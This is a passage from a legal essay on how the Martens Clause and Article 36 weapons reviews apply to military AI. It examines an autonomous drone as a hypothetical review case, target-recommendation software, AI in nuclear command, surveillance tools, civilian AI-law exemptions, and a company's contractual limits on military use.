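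Reviewers judge future use, however, and nothing in Article 36 expressly forbids developing a weapon that fails the review. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the ICRC, concludes that a finding of illegality should stop development or purchase as a matter of law. That is convincing for a purchase, but a government may have a good reason to keep studying a weapon it can't lawfully use, such as learning to defend against it.

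Lawand says a state that makes its own weapons should review a new one at the design stage, again while it tests prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before the purchase, and it can't rely on the seller's opinion or another government's evaluation. A modified weapon needs a new review. The timing is partly about money, since development can take years and an army may end up with a weapon it isn't allowed to use.

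Only 15 to 20 of the Protocol's 174 parties are known to conduct such reviews, according to the ICRC's law and policy blog. Sweden and the United States began theirs in 1974, before the Protocol existed, but the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) describes its reviews as a matter of policy. According to Buchan, the American government has told the CCW that it doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but doesn't say that custom requires them.

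The ICRC argues that the duty to check weapons against humanitarian law also follows from the promise, in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, to respect and ensure respect for the law. Buchan agrees only in part. He thinks the promise obliges every state to check a weapon before fielding it, but not while engineers are still studying or developing it. If he is right, the clause does not legally bind American or Israeli weapons laboratories until a weapon is nearly ready for use.

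### The last question in a review

According to Lawand, reviewers should start with the treaties and customary rules on particular weapons, such as poison or blinding lasers. If none applies, they turn to the general rules, above all the bans on unnecessary suffering and on indiscriminate weapons. "In the absence of relevant treaty or customary rules", they should consider whether the weapon accords with humanity and public conscience. Lawand adds that a weapon not covered by existing rules would violate the clause if it offends either standard in itself.

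That is the broad reading of the clause, which the ICRC's 2017 commentary only attributes to others. Lawand doesn't explain how to apply it. She lists in detail the data reviewers need on a weapon's accuracy, the wounds it causes and its environmental effects, and recommends legal, military, medical, technical and environmental experts. She doesn't mention evidence of public conscience or anyone who could assess it.

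The order of the questions is also a problem, because the general rules are relevant to every weapon and a reviewer who follows the order literally will never reach the clause. On the middle reading, the reviewer should consult the clause earlier, while deciding what the general rules require.

For the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) asked nine governments how they review weapons. Five of the answers show how much governments vary in their treatment of humanity and conscience.

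| State | What reviewers do about humanity and conscience | Force of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Keep the clause in mind, but don't consider it separately | Advisory, usually followed |
| Netherlands | Weigh humanity and ethics to a degree, without necessarily naming them | Binding once the minister decides |
| New Zealand | Don't specifically consider the clause | Binding |
| Norway | May count ethical concerns among "other relevant considerations" | Advisory, with significant weight |
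| United States | Ask three questions, none of them about the clause | Required by policy before purchase |

Britain lists humanity among the principles its reviewers apply, and the survey entries for Germany, Sweden and Switzerland don't mention the clause. Australia, which was not in the survey, includes the clause, but only as a reminder of customary law. New Zealand's reviewers consider likely developments in the law, so they could take the CCW negotiations into account even though they don't consult the clause. Outsiders can't check whether the clause has ever changed the result of a review, because states have no duty to publish their findings and the United States classifies its records.

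American reviewers ask whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited class. The Pentagon does discuss the Martens Clause in its Law of War Manual. *Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a course reader, reprints the relevant chapter of the July 2023 edition. In that chapter, the Pentagon tells its forces to be guided by basic principles when no specific rule applies, and it cites the clause as a treaty provision that reflects this idea. It adds that states have written so many specific rules that armies seldom need to rely on the principles alone.

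This seems more generous than the narrow reading, since it lets principles guide conduct where no rule exists. But the Pentagon defines humanity as forbidding actions that are unnecessary to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently. A killing that is useful, accurate and painless can't violate that principle, whatever it does to the victim's dignity. The principles in the chapter are military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honour, and they don't include public conscience.

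### Reviewing a drone that selects people

Suppose a government wants to buy a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge the size of a hand grenade. It has no radio link after launch. For up to 30 minutes it searches two square kilometres for anyone who matches a stored profile of an adult carrying a rifle, then flies into that person and explodes. The manufacturer supplies a legal opinion that the drone is lawful.

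The opinion doesn't replace the buyer's own review, and Dutch reviewers never accept a manufacturer's legal assurances as sufficient. They would ask for failure rates, test results, wound data and a description of the intended use. They need only consider normal or expected use, which includes use in towns if the army plans it, but not the possibility that a soldier could release the drone over a market. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, reviewers must also be able to understand and predict how the weapon works, and a change in how its software selects targets calls for a new review.

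The 1997 mine treaty covers munitions designed to be placed on or near the ground or another surface and to explode when a person comes close. A drone in flight isn't a mine, but one that can land on a roof and wait for someone to walk past probably is, and a party to the treaty would have to reject that function. Reviewers would also check the drone's plastic frame, because a CCW protocol bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments X-rays can't detect. The drone passes that check if most of its fragments are steel.

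Under the general rules, the drone doesn't cause unnecessary suffering in the legal sense, because it wounds people much as a grenade does. Whether it is indiscriminate depends on where it flies. Suppose that in trials it recognises adults with rifles almost without error. In hills where herders carry rifles, that accuracy would lead it to kill herders. In a trench sector that civilians left months ago, almost everyone with a rifle is an enemy soldier. The reviewers would therefore find some uses unlawful and could approve the drone only for evacuated sectors.

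Surrender is harder to deal with, because a soldier who walks out holding his rifle above his head still matches the drone's target profile. On Schmitt's approach, the reviewers could approve the drone anyway, since artillery also kills soldiers whose surrender nobody can see.

On the narrow reading of the clause, the approval and its conditions stand. Reviewers who take the middle reading would return to Article 41, which leaves open who has to recognise a surrender, and would resolve that doubt in the soldier's favour. They would probably demand a modification, such as a video link that lets a person call off the strike, and software that abandons the attack if the link fails. This would remove much of the drone's advantage where the enemy jams radio signals.

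On the broad reading, the reviewers could reject the drone even for use in the evacuated trench, and even if it could recognise surrender perfectly. To do so, they would have to find that killing a person by matching them to a profile offends humanity or public conscience in itself. The data that Lawand tells them to collect would not help them decide that.

So the clause is more likely to change the conditions than to produce a ban, and the result also depends on who does the review. New Zealand's reviewers would stop before reaching the clause. American reviewers would probably find that the drone satisfies their three questions. But the Pentagon's directive on human judgement, listed in a January 2023 version, also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. That policy could lead to the same video link that the middle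 reading would require as law, although the Pentagon is free to change it.

### Systems further from the trigger

Unlike Article 36, which covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare, the Martens Clause is not limited to these. An AI system that is not a weapon can therefore still closely concern the clause's original subject, people living under occupation.

| System | Is there an armed conflict? | Is it a means or method of warfare? | Whom does humanitarian law bind? |
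|---|---|---|---|
| Target-recommending software | Yes, when an army uses it to plan attacks | Disputed, and national definitions differ | The army that uses it |
| Autonomous cyber operations | Often not, since most hacking happens in peacetime | Yes if it causes physical damage, disputed if it only deletes data | States and organised armed groups |
| AI in nuclear command | Not during peacetime deterrence, but any launch would start or continue one | Yes, as part of a weapon system | Nuclear-armed states |
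| Surveillance and detention tools | Only in war or occupation | Usually not | The occupying or detaining power |
| General-purpose models | Not when a company trains them | Not until an army adapts them for fighting | The army, but not the company as such |

**Target-recommending software.** Buchan distinguishes AI that helps people decide from AI that decides and acts, but admits that the distinction is rather crude. Whether reviewers examine the first kind depends on national rules. The US Army's definition of a weapon system includes only components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect", which excludes a program that ranks targets. Norway requires a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning. Germany's definition of "means of warfare" includes non-weapon objects that directly influence offensive capabilities.

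The rules on attacks apply in any case, and they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving a name. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check targets independently. If the report is accurate, it raises a legal doubt, because the law doesn't specify how much checking counts as verification when a program has already identified the target. The middle reading would favour a rule that someone must examine evidence other than the program's output. This rule doesn't depend on public opposition to decision-support systems, of which surveys find little.

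**Autonomous cyber operations.** Buchan gives Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, as an early example of software that attacks on its own. It spread to computers in many countries but did physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, much as an autonomous drone strikes only what matches its target profile. Lawyers dispute whether humanitarian law applied, since no open war was under way. Outside armed conflict, they rely on the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention, and the clause doesn't help.

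In wartime, software that wrecks a power station is plainly a means of warfare, and the US Air Force reviews the legality of its cyber capabilities as well as its weapons. Deleting data is a harder case. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a leading guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" protected by the rules on attacks. On that view, an AI agent could erase a city's pension records without attacking a civilian object. The middle reading clearly applies here, because the meaning of "object" is uncertain and civilians would be harmed.

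**AI in nuclear command.** Britain exempts nuclear weapons from its Article 36 reviews because it holds that the Protocol's rules don't apply to them. Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, takes a similar view. The Martens Clause still applies, because in 1996 the International Court of Justice treated it as customary law older than the Protocol and relied on it when discussing nuclear weapons. The clause therefore covers AI in nuclear command even where no weapons review does.

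It is less clear what the clause would require. Wellerstein (2018), a historian of nuclear weapons, notes that the Pentagon's 2016 manual mentions nuclear weapons mostly in connection with proportionality, which concerns the harm a strike does, not who orders it. The clause could support a rule that a person must decide on any launch. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have made similar commitments. These are political statements, so they are weak evidence of *opinio juris*. But hardly any government defends the opposite view, which brings human control of nuclear launches closer to a shared dictate of conscience than most questions about military AI.

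**Surveillance and detention tools.** An occupying army may intern a civilian only if it "considers it necessary, for imperative reasons of security". The Pentagon cites this rule in its manual and warns against confusing necessity with convenience. Suppose the army uses software to score residents from phone records and camera footage, then detains everyone above a certain score. Most countries would probably not subject the software to a weapons review. But if no official looked at a person's case, it is doubtful that the army "considered" the detention necessary. On the middle reading, an official would have to decide each case. Outside war and occupation, police use of the same software comes under human rights law and national law instead.

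A company that trains a general-purpose AI model in peacetime is not a party to a conflict, but humanitarian law can apply to the people who run companies. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because he knew the gas would be used to kill people. The court didn't need the Martens Clause to condemn those killings, and knowing that customers might misuse a model is very different from knowing about a particular crime.

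If an army adopts the model, its reviewers will find it hard to assess, because they judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Germany decides case by case whether to review dual-use systems, and reviews those whose intended use clearly contributes to the conduct of warfare. That suggests reviewing each military application, such as compiling a target list, rather than the model as a whole. Even then, Buchan warns, developers can't always explain why a neural network acts as it does.

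### Exemptions in civilian AI law

Laws on civilian AI mostly leave out the military. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them. For example, the Act forbids building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, but an army could build one for a wartime watchlist without breaking the Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence too.

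EU legislators justified the exemption in the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction) by calling public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other defence activities. But no treaty deals specifically with military AI. The clause was written for this sort of gap, so a defence ministry could not treat the exemption as permission to do whatever treaties don't forbid. The clause applies only in armed conflict, though. If a ministry tests a surveillance model on its own population in peacetime, neither the Act nor the clause applies, and only human rights law and national law limit what it does.

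### Limits in a company's terms

In the United States, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set limits by agreement. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

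The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Neither reported ground depends on the laws of war.

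A company's terms can be much more precise than the Martens Clause, and they can take effect before a war begins. But they bind only a customer that accepts them, the army can buy a model from someone else, and the company can change them. The limit on surveillance covered only Americans, while the clause protects people on every side of a war.

One can also reasonably object that voters never chose a private firm to decide how their army fights. Any supplier may decline to sell, but when a government depends on a few suppliers, their policies could narrow its options. This objection would not apply if a statute or treaty set the same limits.

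The company's position might count as slight evidence of public conscience because, like the 2018 pledge by researchers and companies, it involved a sacrifice. But one firm can't speak for the public, and its commercial interests may affect its principles in either direction.

### Taking the clause into other fields

The International Law Commission has already extended the clause beyond people. Its 2022 principles on the environment in armed conflict include one headed "Martens Clause". It provides that, in cases international agreements don't cover, "the environment remains under the protection and authority" of principles derived from custom, humanity and public conscience. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution containing the principles, but it doesn't make them binding.

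This is a poor model for AI. The Commission extended the clause to something that needed protection and didn't clearly have it. With AI, people need the protection, and the clause already protects them in war, whatever technology their enemy uses. A "Martens Clause for AI" on the same pattern would only repeat that protection.

A December 2025 proposal is more relevant because it would extend the clause to peacetime. A study group of the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA) wants to add the clause to the preamble of a planned treaty on crimes against humanity, which states are due to negotiate in 2028 and 2029. Such crimes, which include murder, imprisonment and persecution in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, don't require a war. ABILA's *Martens Clause* (2025) proposes that, in cases no agreement covers, "the human person" remains under the protection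 of the same three sources and keeps the fundamental rights that international law recognises.

The group's position has historical support. In June 1945 Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, relied on the clause to argue that Nazi atrocities had been crimes under international law since at least 1907. The group also offers a practical reason. Many governments fear that writing the crimes into a treaty will stop customary law from developing, and the clause would make clear that it can continue to develop.

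The clause could then matter for AI that helps a government identify and imprison a minority. Judges could not use a preamble to widen the definition of a crime, because people must be able to know in advance what is criminal. They could more safely use it to interpret a state's duty to prevent such crimes, for example to decide whether that duty covers exporting detention software to a government that is already persecuting people. A state might then have to control its companies more closely, but no one would go to prison under a widened definition.

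The proposal could also serve as a model for treaties on civilian AI that exempt military uses. Their drafters could add a sentence affirming that custom, humanity and public conscience still protect people affected by exempted systems. Martens's declaration offered similar protection in 1899 for cases the delegates had failed to settle. The sentence would not ban anything or bind companies, but it would stop a government from presenting an exemption as permission. Drafters should probably confine it to military systems, because human rights treaties already set more precise standards for civilian life and judges would have little reason to prefer a vaguer one.
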